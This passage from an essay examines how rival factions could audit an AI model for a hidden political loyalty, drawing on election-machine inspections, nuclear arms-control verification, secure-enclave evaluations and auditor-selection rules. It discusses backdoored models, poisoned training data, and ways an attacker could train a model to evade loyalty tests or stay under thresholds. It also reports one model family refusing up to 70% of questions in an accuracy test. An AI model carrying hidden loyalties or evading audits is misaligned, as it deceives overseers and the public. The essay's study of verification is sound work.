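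This mattered because polling stations also took voters' fingerprints, on separate devices, to stop anyone voting twice. Someone who knew both the order of the votes and the order in which voters arrived might be able to work out how each person had voted. The EU mission considered this a remote possibility. But many Venezuelans had reason to fear it, because government supporters had already circulated the names of people who signed a petition for a recall vote against President Hugo Chávez, and some signatories said they had lost their jobs as a result.

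The opposition demanded that the authority remove the fingerprint devices. On 28 November the authority agreed not to use them, which made it much harder to match votes to voters. The next day, the main opposition parties began to withdraw from the election anyway. Turnout was about 25%, and Chávez's supporters won all 167 seats.

The EU mission was surprised by the withdrawal but also reported widespread distrust of the electoral authority. The opposition also complained about the voter register and the authority's board, which it thought the government controlled. Critics suspected that the parties expected to lose. Either way, removing the devices addressed only one of the reasons for the boycott. Similarly, a faction in a joint AI audit could find a flaw and still distrust the developer after it was fixed.

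The search itself still worked well. The technician had a working machine to test and a strong motive, and could demonstrate the flaw in front of neutral witnesses, so the authority couldn't easily dismiss it as a partisan claim. AI auditors could copy this by having neutral experts watch each faction reproduce its findings. However, the Venezuelan flaw was probably a design mistake that nobody had tried to hide, so its discovery is weaker evidence that rivals could find a loyalty that a skilled attacker had concealed.

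### Why source code is easier to inspect than a trained model

Programmers write voting software as instructions that other programmers can read. An inspector can find the code that adds a vote to a candidate's total and trace what happens to that vote. If a line transferred every tenth vote to another candidate, the inspector could point to it, and a rival party's inspector could read it too.

A language model has billions of weights, and no single weight contains an instruction such as "protect the governor". A loyalty could depend on many of them, and the same weights could also help the model write poetry or fix software. Researchers have tools for studying how weights work together, but two factions could look at the same activity inside a model and disagree about what it means.

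Source code isn't perfectly transparent either. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a corrupted compiler could add a secret way into a program whose source code looked clean. The compiler could also add the same trick to its next version, much as an AI model with a hidden loyalty could pass it to its successor. Brazil's rules sensibly let parties inspect compilers too.

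The closest equivalent to source code in AI is the training code and training data, while the weights are more like the compiled program. Brazil's inspectors can check the compiled files against the source. Auditors of a leading AI model would struggle to do the same, because repeating the training would be extremely expensive and small differences in the order of calculations could still produce different weights. They would need records made during the original training to show that the data they read had produced the model. They would also have to search a vast amount of text, where a few poisoned examples could each look ordinary.

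## How distrustful states inspect the same object

Brazil's parties can read the code they inspect, but nuclear inspectors often have to check an object they aren't allowed to see. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, its rivals want proof that the container holds weapons plutonium, but a full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. An AI developer has a similar worry about its model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Arms-control scientists have spent decades looking for measurements that both sides can trust, and some AI researchers now want to adapt their methods.

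### Certification and authentication

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes an inspection with two parties. The host owns the object and declares what it is, and the inspectors check the declaration. The host must certify the measuring instrument, which means making sure it can't leak secrets. The inspectors must authenticate it, which means making sure its readings reflect the true state of the object. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) applies both terms to the whole inspection, not only to the hardware.

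Satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. Inspectors could trust an instrument they had built, and a host could trust one that displayed nothing. Satisfying both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. During that examination, the inspectors could hide a transmitter in it, or the host could rig it to pass any object.

MacArthur and colleagues propose starting with joint design. Neither side may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand, and either can veto the whole design. They also expect reciprocity to encourage some restraint, because the host at one visit will be the inspector at the next. But they set aside cases where one side isn't committed to the agreement. Auditors of AI models can't do that, because an executive who had planted a loyalty would want the audit to fail and wouldn't have a later turn as inspector to worry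 about.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a set of hardware, software and procedures that surrounds the object and the instruments and lets out only what both sides have agreed to release. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, in *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, describe one called the AVNG, which Russian scientists built after years of joint meetings with American ones. It works in four steps:

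1. The host puts a closed container inside the machine, near detectors for neutrons and gamma rays.
2. A computer inside the barrier uses the detectors' readings to work out how much plutonium the container holds, and in what mixture of isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights).
3. The computer compares each result with a threshold that both sides agreed beforehand.
4. Only the answers leave the barrier, as a green light for yes or a red light for no.

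The AVNG checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material. Inspectors who saw a green light for mass would learn that the container held more than 2 kilograms, but not whether it held 3 or 5.

Three green lights prove very little by themselves, because a machine that always showed green would look the same. The AVNG therefore had a second mode, in which the operators could open its doors and show the full readings on a screen if the item inside wasn't secret. This helps only if the machine measures secret and non-secret items in the same way, so the designers gave it separate computers for control and measurement. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the control computer received signals about whether the item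 was secret but could not pass anything to the measuring computer. The measuring computer therefore had no way to give accurate readings only when inspectors could see them in full.

Brazil's electoral court also worried that voting machines might detect a test, and AI auditors have the same worry about models. The AVNG's solution is hard to apply to a model because the model has to read the auditor's prompt, which may reveal the test.

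In June 2009, Russian scientists demonstrated the AVNG to American observers in the closed city of Sarov. The Americans sat in a conference room while the Russians ran the machine in a secure area. Each afternoon, the Americans watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned requests during the measurements, such as asking the operators to wave at the camera, and looked for the response in the video. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the machine would measure next and could compare its results with the sample's certified values. Thron and colleagues think such precautions build confidence in layers but generally can't make it absolute.

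### The Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG continued work begun in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. In that project, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, wanted a way to put plutonium from weapons programmes under permanent inspection. Shea, who led the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

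The three parties made the progress they did partly by limiting what inspectors had to confirm. They considered having inspectors confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model, but this raised much greater security concerns. They settled for confirming that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass, without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. To decide how many containers to check, they assumed that the loss of about 1% of the stock could signal a strategic change. AI auditors have no such margin, because a single model with a hidden loyalty could have strategic consequences if an important ministry used it.

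The project's final report found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the inspections. By November 2001, Russia and the United States had also nearly agreed on a model legal agreement. But the administrations of their new presidents, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, were less supportive. The parties declared the project a success and closed it in 2002, leaving each country to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither did. If Shea's account is broadly right, the two rivals solved most of a very hard technical problem but didn't use the solution. He may be a little generous about how ready the system was, given his role, though he acknowledges that significant practical issues remained.

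### What Britain and Norway built and couldn't solve

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, so Britain can't legally help Norway learn how to make them. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper the two countries wrote for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they began designing an information barrier together in 2007 without using any weapons secrets. They built a portable, battery-powered device from ordinary commercial components. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They wrote its software in both a high-level and a low-level language to find out which was easier to check.

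The device worked in the laboratory. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on reference samples in 2014. They still hadn't established how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field, and called the device a research tool.

An exercise in December 2010 went less well. British staff played the host, a fictional nuclear state called Torland, at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania, who had to plan how they would later monitor the dismantling of warheads. For security reasons, the host withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how it had built the containers. The inspectors couldn't work out whether someone could smuggle material out or the host could fake the conditions around a detector. Safety rules on fire and explosives also cut into their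 time. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

These inspectors would have learned little even from a perfect instrument, because they didn't understand the place where they would use it. Factions auditing an AI model could easily have the same problem. They might test the weights thoroughly without knowing what standing instructions the model gets in a government office or who can retrain it.

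Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. They warn that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI for weeks or months may make the same mistake, and a rival on the team who is slower to trust the hosts could help.

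Delegates at a 2011 workshop between the two countries discussed a more basic difficulty, which they called the initialization problem. Before inspectors can follow a warhead through dismantling, they have to establish that the object they start with is a warhead. The information barrier doesn't fully solve this, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass.

### Choosing devices at random

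If both sides want to be the last to inspect an instrument in private, the host can supply several copies and let the inspectors choose. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the inspectors pick one copy at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. The host doesn't know in advance which copies they will pick for each purpose.

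Suppose the host supplies 20 devices and has altered 4 of them, and the inspectors pick 10 at random to take apart. All 4 altered devices escape only if all 10 choices come from the 16 honest ones. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of this is

C(16, 10) / C(20, 10) = 8,008 / 184,756 ≈ 4.3%

The host then needs the inspectors to use an altered device for the measurement. If they choose one of the remaining 10 at random, there is a 40% chance that it is altered, so the whole trick works about 1.7% of the time. Altering just one device would work slightly more often, 5% of the time, because that device has a 50% chance of escaping inspection and then a 10% chance of being used, but the host would also have a 50% chance of getting caught.

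This assumes that the inspectors recognise every altered device they open. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance that they notice nothing rises from 4.3% to about 31%. With a 10% chance, it rises to about 81%. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection lets inspectors check devices at a better time and place, but they still have to check them. The inspectors also have to be sure that nobody has changed the chosen devices since the selection, which is difficult when a device is in a building far inside the host's borders.

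In an audit of an AI model, random selection would be useful for checking computers or for choosing which of a company's servers to examine. It wouldn't help with inspecting the weights themselves, because every copy of the file is the same and examining more copies wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the auditor couldn't recognise in the first.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier measures secret information and then hides it. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test whose detectors never record that information.

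To illustrate the idea with marbles, suppose a host has two closed cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but won't reveal the number. If each cup holds 30, the host privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket. Both buckets end up with 100, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not that they held 30. A dishonest host whose cups held 30 and 20 could prepare buckets of 70 and 80, but there would be a 50% chance that the inspector chose the pairing that didn't bring both to 100. Over five rounds with fresh buckets, the host's chance of passing all five would be about 3%.

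In the nuclear version, one "cup" is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the other is the object under test. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into a set of detectors. The host has preloaded each detector so that its starting count plus the expected neutron count equals the same fixed total. If the objects match, all the detectors finish at that total, apart from random noise, and the inspectors see a blank image.

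This method needs a genuine warhead to compare against. Inspectors might get one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes. AI auditors have no such reference, because even a model that millions of people already use may have a hidden loyalty. A similar test could show that two models were identical without revealing their weights, but two models with the same hidden loyalty would pass.

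### Argentina and Brazil, and New START

Argentina and Brazil have the closest working equivalent to an inspection team drawn from rivals. Both countries had developed nuclear technology outside full international inspection, and each suspected the other's intentions. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did. ABACC sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. Under a separate agreement, the IAEA inspects the same sites and draws its own conclusions, so no one has to rely on the two neighbours alone. Both agreements are still in force.

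ABACC's success is encouraging, but Argentina and Brazil had decided to end their rivalry before they created it, and neither had a bomb to hide. Its inspectors mostly check that the amount of nuclear material at a site matches the records. Secrecy still caused a dispute in 2004, when Brazil used panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from the IAEA, saying it wanted to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA eventually compromised on a more limited view of the equipment.

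The United States and Russia had a much more hostile relationship but still inspected each other under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In some, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other almost daily of the movement of their forces, according to Arms Control Today's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*.

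The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020. They were due to resume in August 2022, but Russia refused, citing American support for Ukraine (UPI, 2022). According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, though Russia promised to respect the main limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries lost their treaty right to inspect each other's deployed strategic weapons. They also no longer had any legally binding limits on those weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

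New START's methods seem to have worked for nine years, but a state could stop taking part. Factions within one country are in a better position, in principle, because a court could order a developer to admit the auditors. That protection would be much weaker if the model served the government.

### Inspecting a model whose weights are secret

The nearest thing to an information barrier in AI is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts from MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. The enclave kept the prompts secret from Google and the model's weights secret from the evaluators.

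One side starts the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privileges. The enclave then issues a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side can build the same software from public source code and check that the hashes match before sending in its weights or prompts. No code runs unless both sides approve it, and the evaluators receive summary scores. Each side may keep part of its code secret, but the enclave limits those parts to approved functions that can't send data out. This rule is looser than the one for nuclear instruments, which bans hidden parts.

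The pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes that trial as a successful demonstration of shared control, with a test that ran in under two hours. But Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2, then five years old, and the test data had five rows.

An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. Google owned both the model and the cloud in the 2026 pilot, so the evaluators were relying mainly on the chip makers. An American party might accept this, but China and the United States probably wouldn't accept each other's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the methods for securing basic evaluations nearly solved in theory, but warns that existing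 hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Its alternative is a data centre that both sides trust, although inspectors might then struggle to confirm that the host had brought the right model.

States could also take apart randomly chosen chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that destructive testing of hardware samples belongs to the treaty-grade level of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. The calculation about the 20 devices explains part of the difficulty, because a flaw hidden among billions of transistors is much harder to recognise than a spare circuit in a neutron detector.

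*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests a way around this, though so far only as a schematic design. A gateway device would sit on the cable between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic, so that the other party could later check whether the operator had run anything it hadn't declared. Factions might use such records to check that a ministry was using the model they had audited.

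A broader plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), groups more than 20 verification mechanisms into six layers. It notes that testing public models would miss secret uses, such as a disinformation operation, and that inspectors may need to examine a model's training history as well as its behaviour.

Two parties auditing a developer could combine these methods. They would design the test machine together, let the developer certify several copies, then choose at random one to use and others to take apart. Each party would run the same analysis separately, and any difference between their results would indicate tampering or error. The restrictions on what leaves the machine could be limited to the weights, internal activity and training data. The auditors could take full transcripts away, since anyone with a subscription can already read a public model's replies.

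A strict information barrier would make the search for hidden loyalties harder. An investigator who finds an odd pattern inside a model wants to look more closely, and a barrier that shows only a red or green light doesn't allow that. Nuclear inspections can use such a barrier because the inspectors already know what they are looking for.

### A warhead has a known signature

Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at the same energies in Russia and Britain, so physicists in both countries can agree on what a detector should show. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this treaty as an example and notes that AI has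 nothing comparable, because no method of studying a model's inner workings yet produces evidence that all experts would accept.

A secret loyalty has no standard signature. Two parties could invent a threshold, such as failing any model that treats one governor more kindly than others in over 5% of matched tests. But an attacker who learned the threshold could train the model to stay at 4%, or to show its loyalty only in situations the tests didn't cover. A host can also cheat a radiation detector, with shielding or a decoy, but it can't change the gamma rays that plutonium emits.

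Of the four conditions for exposure, arms-control methods mainly help with access. With them, a developer could be more willing to open its weights to people it distrusts, and each faction could be more confident that the other hasn't rigged the machine. The audit would be about as likely to find a hidden loyalty as before, or less likely if the barrier hid too much.

The methods would fit much better once auditors had found a loyalty, because the auditors would then have something like a signature to look for. If a set of prompts reliably made a model protect one senator, both parties could agree to use those prompts as a test. They could run it on every later version, including secret ones inside a ministry, and reveal only whether the model passed. A pass would show that the model no longer protected the senator when given those prompts, but the developer might have removed only the symptom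 that the auditors knew about.

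## Who gets a seat and how members are picked

In an arms-control treaty, the countries that sign also send the inspectors. An AI model has no signatories, so somebody has to decide which factions may examine it and who will represent them. Suppose an American company sells a chatbot worldwide, and its users include US federal agencies, a Brazilian ministry and a chain of Kenyan hospitals. A new law creates a ten-seat team to audit it.

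### Four ways to fill ten seats

The seats could go to parties in proportion to their votes. In the 2024 elections to the House of Representatives, Republicans won about 50% of the vote and Democrats about 47%, so on a ten-seat team each would get five seats and the small parties would get none. Splitting the seats equally between the two largest parties gives the same result. The results differ when one party is far ahead. A governing party with 60% of the vote would get six seats under the proportional rule. Equal shares seem safer for these audits, because that party may also be the one best placed to have a loyalty installed.

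Splitting a team equally between the two largest parties leaves out many people in countries with many parties. Brazil's two largest parties won only about a third of the seats in the lower house in 2022, so a Brazilian team would exclude the parties that won the rest. In the United States, the rule excludes anyone without a party. More than four in ten Americans tell the polling firm Gallup that they are independents, though many of them lean towards one party.

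Neither rule gives a seat to the Brazilian ministry or the Kenyan hospitals. Allocating seats by world population wouldn't help much. India and China would get about two each, and the United States would get one at most. China's seats would presumably go to the Chinese Communist Party, which faces no competitive elections and is high on most lists of possible principals.

A third rule would give seats to whoever has most to fear from the model. This is the only one of the four that gives foreign users a seat because of what the model could do to them. But who has most to fear depends on whom the model serves, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. The opposition party and foreign governments should worry if it serves the president, and competitors and regulators should worry if it serves the company's chief executive. Anyone can also claim to be afraid. The philosopher Robert Goodin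 argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect deserves a say in it, then nearly everybody deserves a say in nearly everything. A narrower test, such as whether a government already relies on the model for official work, would at least give the Brazilian ministry a seat.

Drawing names by lottery gives people with no party a fair chance of a seat, but a small team can miss a small group. If 3% of the population supports a party, there is about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that ten people drawn at random will include none of its supporters. A draw among Americans also leaves out foreigners. And a randomly chosen citizen probably won't know which donor a governor owes a favour, so a lottery loses much of the suspicion that makes rivals useful.

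A mixture of rules is probably better than any single rule. For instance, a team could have three seats for each large party, two for people with no party and two for foreign governments that use the model. However, the developer has to trust each extra faction with its secrets.

### Rival developers

Competing AI companies already employ people who can test a leading model, and they stand to win customers if a competitor's model turns out to be compromised. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published the results in August.

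Both reports included results that were awkward for the company that wrote them. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models refused far fewer but made more mistakes. This is a mildly encouraging sign that competitors can be candid.

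The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are much weaker evidence that competitors would find a secret loyalty. Neither company had access to the other's weights, and neither published a test for loyalty to a particular person or party. Both had also volunteered. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said OpenAI could still use the model for safety testing. If competitors were to hold permanent seats, a law would have to guarantee them access for testing. It would also have to stop their engineers from using what they learned about how the model was built at their own companies, which is difficult because they would remember it.

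### When the company hands out the seats

In May 2018, Facebook announced two outside reviews of itself. Laura Murphy, who had run the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office in Washington, led an audit of the company's effect on civil rights. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, led a review of complaints that Facebook was biased against conservatives.

Murphy's audit lasted two years and produced three reports. The last, in July 2020, sharply criticised Facebook for leaving up posts by President Trump and described some of its decisions as serious setbacks for civil rights. Kyl's team interviewed 133 conservative politicians, groups and individuals, and published an eight-page report on their concerns in August 2019. The report didn't establish whether Facebook was biased. Facebook relaxed a ban on advertisements showing medical tubes, which had affected anti-abortion groups.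 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was unimpressed and wanted a trusted outsider to examine the company's algorithm and internal documents.

Murphy's final report shows that an auditor invited by the company isn't always gentle. But the two reviews don't amount to a rival-faction audit, even one with parallel teams, because each side examined its own complaint with its own method. Neither Murphy nor Kyl had a role in checking the other's evidence, including whether the complaints Kyl collected were true. Each side could read the report about its own grievance and ignore the other report.

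Meta, Facebook's parent company, later gave a role to only one side. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued the company in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed he took part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Under a settlement that August, he became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias in its AI. Meta didn't announce an adviser from the left to work with him. Starbuck had a real grievance, but he got the role through a lawsuit, at a time when his political allies controlled the federal government. A company that picks its own factions has a strong incentive to pick the ones that can hurt it most, and these may include the faction its model secretly serves.

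### California's commission

California has a more careful way to choose a politically mixed body. Its Citizens Redistricting Commission draws the boundaries of electoral districts, a job that legislators used to do for themselves. The California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) sets out how its 14 members get their seats:

1. Any registered voter can apply. The State Auditor removes people with conflicts of interest, including anyone who in the past ten years has run for state or federal office, worked for a party, lobbied, or given a candidate $2,000 or more in a year. The same bar applies if a close relative did any of these things.
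2. The State Auditor draws the names of three professional auditors by lot, one from each of the two largest parties and one from neither. They choose the 60 best-qualified applicants, in separate pools of 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 others.
3. Four legislative leaders, two from each chamber, can each strike up to two names from each pool. This removes at most 24 people.
4. The State Auditor draws eight commissioners by lot from the names that remain: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others.
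5. Those eight choose six more, two from each pool. The choice needs at least five votes, including two from each party's members and one from the others.

The commission therefore always has five Democrats, five Republicans and four others. In the first round, in 2010, the leaders used all 24 of their strikes on the 60 applicants, according to the State of California's *Citizens Redistricting Commission (CRC)*. They used all 24 again in 2020, according to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission's *Final Six Members of 2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Selected* (2020).

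Separate party pools prevent a one-party panel, which would occur about 3% of the time if six people were drawn at random from a single pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Because the strikes come before the draw, a leader can block a person but can't install one. Each chamber's majority and minority leaders have the same number of strikes, however large the majority is.

Suppose Republicans put five secret loyalists in the Republican pool. If the two Democratic leaders recognised all five, they could strike four. The Republican leaders would presumably use their own four strikes on other people, leaving 12 names, including one loyalist. That person would have a 25% chance of being among the three drawn, and could still be chosen in the last step. But strikes don't help against a loyalist nobody recognises, and an executive who could hide a loyalty in a model might also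 be able to keep a candidate's loyalty out of their CV.

Strikes can also remove people for reasons unrelated to fairness. The USC Schwarzenegger Institute found that strikes meaningfully reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw, after the screening panel had increased it. In an AI audit, each party might strike the other side's most skilled investigators, whom it has most reason to fear. After two rounds, that would leave a balanced team that was unlikely to find anything.

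California's selection method also relies on a large supply of applicants. More than 20,000 people applied for the 2020 commission, and drawing fair districts takes judgement and patience more than rare technical skill.

### Picking one neutral expert

Some designs need only one person whom both sides accept, such as a chair or lead investigator. Arbitration agencies, which help companies and unions settle disputes out of court, have long used a method that would work here. Both sides get the same list with an odd number of names. If there are five names, each side privately strikes two and ranks the other three. Of the candidates neither side struck, the one with the best combined rank gets the job, and a lottery settles ties.

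This works well if both sides are honest, but *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight) shows why they may not be. Suppose two parties are choosing from Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve. Democrats like Ana best and Ben second, Republicans like Ben best and Ana second, and after that both rank Cal, Dee and Eve in that order. If everyone is honest, both strike Dee and Eve, and Ana and Ben tie. But if Democrats expect Republicans to strike Dee and Eve, they can strike Ben and Cal themselves, which leaves only Ana. If Republicans also try this and strike Ana and Cal, only Dee and Eve are left. Dee gets the job, although both parties would have preferred any of the three people they struck.

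The two sides are most likely to misrepresent their preferences when they partly agree. If they rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, neither can gain by being dishonest while the other is honest. Two parties choosing an AI auditor would probably disagree about candidates' politics but agree about who is competent, so each may leave a plainly unqualified candidate for the other to strike.

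De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight propose shortlisting instead. One side picks three of the five names, and the other side chooses one of those three. In the example, Democrats going first would shortlist Ana, Dee and Eve, and Republicans would choose Ana. If Republicans went first, Ben would get the job, so a coin toss should decide the order. Whatever the rankings, if both sides choose sensibly, the person picked will be in the top three for both, and nobody else on the list would suit both sides better.

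They tested the two methods on 158 New York University students, 70 using strike-and-rank and 88 using shortlisting. The students played 40 rounds in changing pairs. The five options were worth from $0 to $1, in a different order for each player, and both players knew both orders. The table shows how often a pair ended up with a bad result, meaning an option that was in either player's bottom two or was worse for both than another option.

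| Players' rankings | Strike-and-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites | 27% | 18% |
| Same, except for the order of the top two | 9% | 3% |
| Same top three, with an obvious compromise | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every row, though the difference in the third was too small to be meaningful. Under strike-and-rank, 50% to 74% of choices were not honest, depending on the rankings. Practice helped only when the rankings were exact opposites. In that case, 41% of strike-and-rank results failed among students who met it early, compared with 11% among those who met it late. So two truly hostile parties with experienced lawyers might do well enough with strike-and-rank.

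The students were playing for small sums and knew each other's preferences exactly. Parties choosing a real auditor wouldn't have that knowledge. De Clippel and colleagues also found suggestive evidence in New Jersey's public-sector labour disputes. In 249 cases, an employer had ranked the same two arbitrators twice without either getting a case in between. The employer reversed its order in about a third of these, which is hard to explain if employers were simply reporting whom they preferred. Shortlisting still needs someone to write the original list, and it is designed for two sides. Adding a third party or a foreign government would require a different method.

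### Whether a faction's expert stays partisan

In many international arbitrations, each side appoints one arbitrator and a third person chairs the panel, a structure close to that of a rival-faction audit. Brower reports in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale* that Albert Jan van den Berg, an arbitrator, examined 150 published decisions in disputes between investors and states and found dissenting opinions in 34. Nearly all the dissents came from the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed.

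That pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, partly because an arbitrator whose side wins has little to dissent from. To dissent against the side that appointed them, arbitrators would have to reject its case after both the chair and the opponent's arbitrator had accepted it, which should be rare even if everyone is only slightly biased. In more than three-quarters of the decisions nobody dissented, so the loser's arbitrator either agreed or decided not to object in public.

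Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, also objects that van den Berg counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result. In a similar study by Sergio Puig, 35 of the 54 separate opinions (65%) favoured the side that had appointed the writer, 19 were unclear, and none went against that side. So "nearly all" probably overstates the bias, but the opinions still lean heavily towards the appointing side.

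The dissents also can't show whether being appointed changes people or whether each side picks someone who already agrees with it. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two with an experiment on professional arbitrators. They described an imaginary dispute and told some participants that one side had appointed them. The others had a blind appointment, meaning they didn't know who had chosen them. Everyone decided how to divide the costs of the case. According to Puig's summary of the results from 266 participants, in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, arbitrators who thought a side had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

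This is better evidence than any count of dissents, because the experiment assigned the types of appointment at random. The result is also a little alarming, since the participants were professionals with no real client to please. However, arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, so the effect could be smaller on questions with a clearer answer. The experiment also tested people individually, so it can't show how much of the bias would survive a discussion with two colleagues.

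Puig suggests keeping arbitrators from learning who appointed them. In an AI audit, each party could nominate experts through an intermediary who concealed where the names came from. The experts would keep their own political suspicions, which are useful for a search, but would owe nothing to a known sponsor. They could often guess who had nominated them, though, since a registered Republican, for example, would have a fairly good idea.

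### Open partisans with a neutral chair

The opposite approach is to accept the bias and balance it. Hans Smit wanted to ban party-appointed arbitrators unless everyone openly accepted that they were advocates. Rogers would keep some duties of impartiality but treat these arbitrators as devil's advocates. Panels that value politeness and consensus can overlook obvious objections, and an arbitrator appointed by the losing side has a reason to raise them. Each side's appointee also limits how far the other's can go. People who use arbitration also seem to like choosing an arbitrator. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79% of respondents said party appointments gave them more confidence in the process, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions to appoint good arbitrators for them.

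Open partisanship can also turn into secret collusion. Rogers's article recounts a border dispute between Croatia and Slovenia in which the Slovenian arbitrator was allegedly recorded passing the panel's secret discussions to his government's side and planning strategy with it. A party's nominee on an AI audit could likewise tell a suspected senator which tests were coming, and anyone with access to the model could then train it to pass them.

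If two partisans always vote for their own side, the chair decides every disputed question, and the verdict is only as reliable as the chair. The partisans can still influence the verdict through what they find and what they force the chair to consider. It therefore makes sense to have them search for hidden loyalties and argue their case, since others can rerun their probes, but not to let them decide the verdict. The two parties could pick the chair by shortlisting.

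### Too few qualified auditors

All of these methods assume there are enough good candidates to strike some and still fill the team. Very few people can search a frontier model's weights and training data for something a skilled attacker has hidden. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's short lists of embedded evaluators, which suggests the field is small.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many people learned the necessary skills at the companies they would be auditing. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. A ten-year bar like the one for California's redistricting commission, applied to former employers, would keep her off an audit of OpenAI's models until the 2030s. The rule is a good one for redistricting, but in AI it could exclude a large share of the competent candidates. A shorter bar, or one limited to people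 who still own shares in the company, might be a better compromise.

Party balance causes another shortage. Employees of large American technology companies have given most of their political donations to Democrats in recent elections, so qualified Republicans may be scarce. Suppose 200 people were qualified and 10% of them were registered Republicans. All 20 would have to go into the Republican pool, with no chance to select the best of them, and the strikes could remove eight. If the Republican team were visibly weaker, its party could fairly say that the audit was only nominally balanced.

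The shortage of technically trained nominees is less serious if the factions suggest which loyalties to look for and a shared pool of engineers runs the tests. Most nominees then only need to know politics and enough statistics to spot a bad comparison, though each side would want a few technically trained people to watch the engineers work.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for party-balanced bodies

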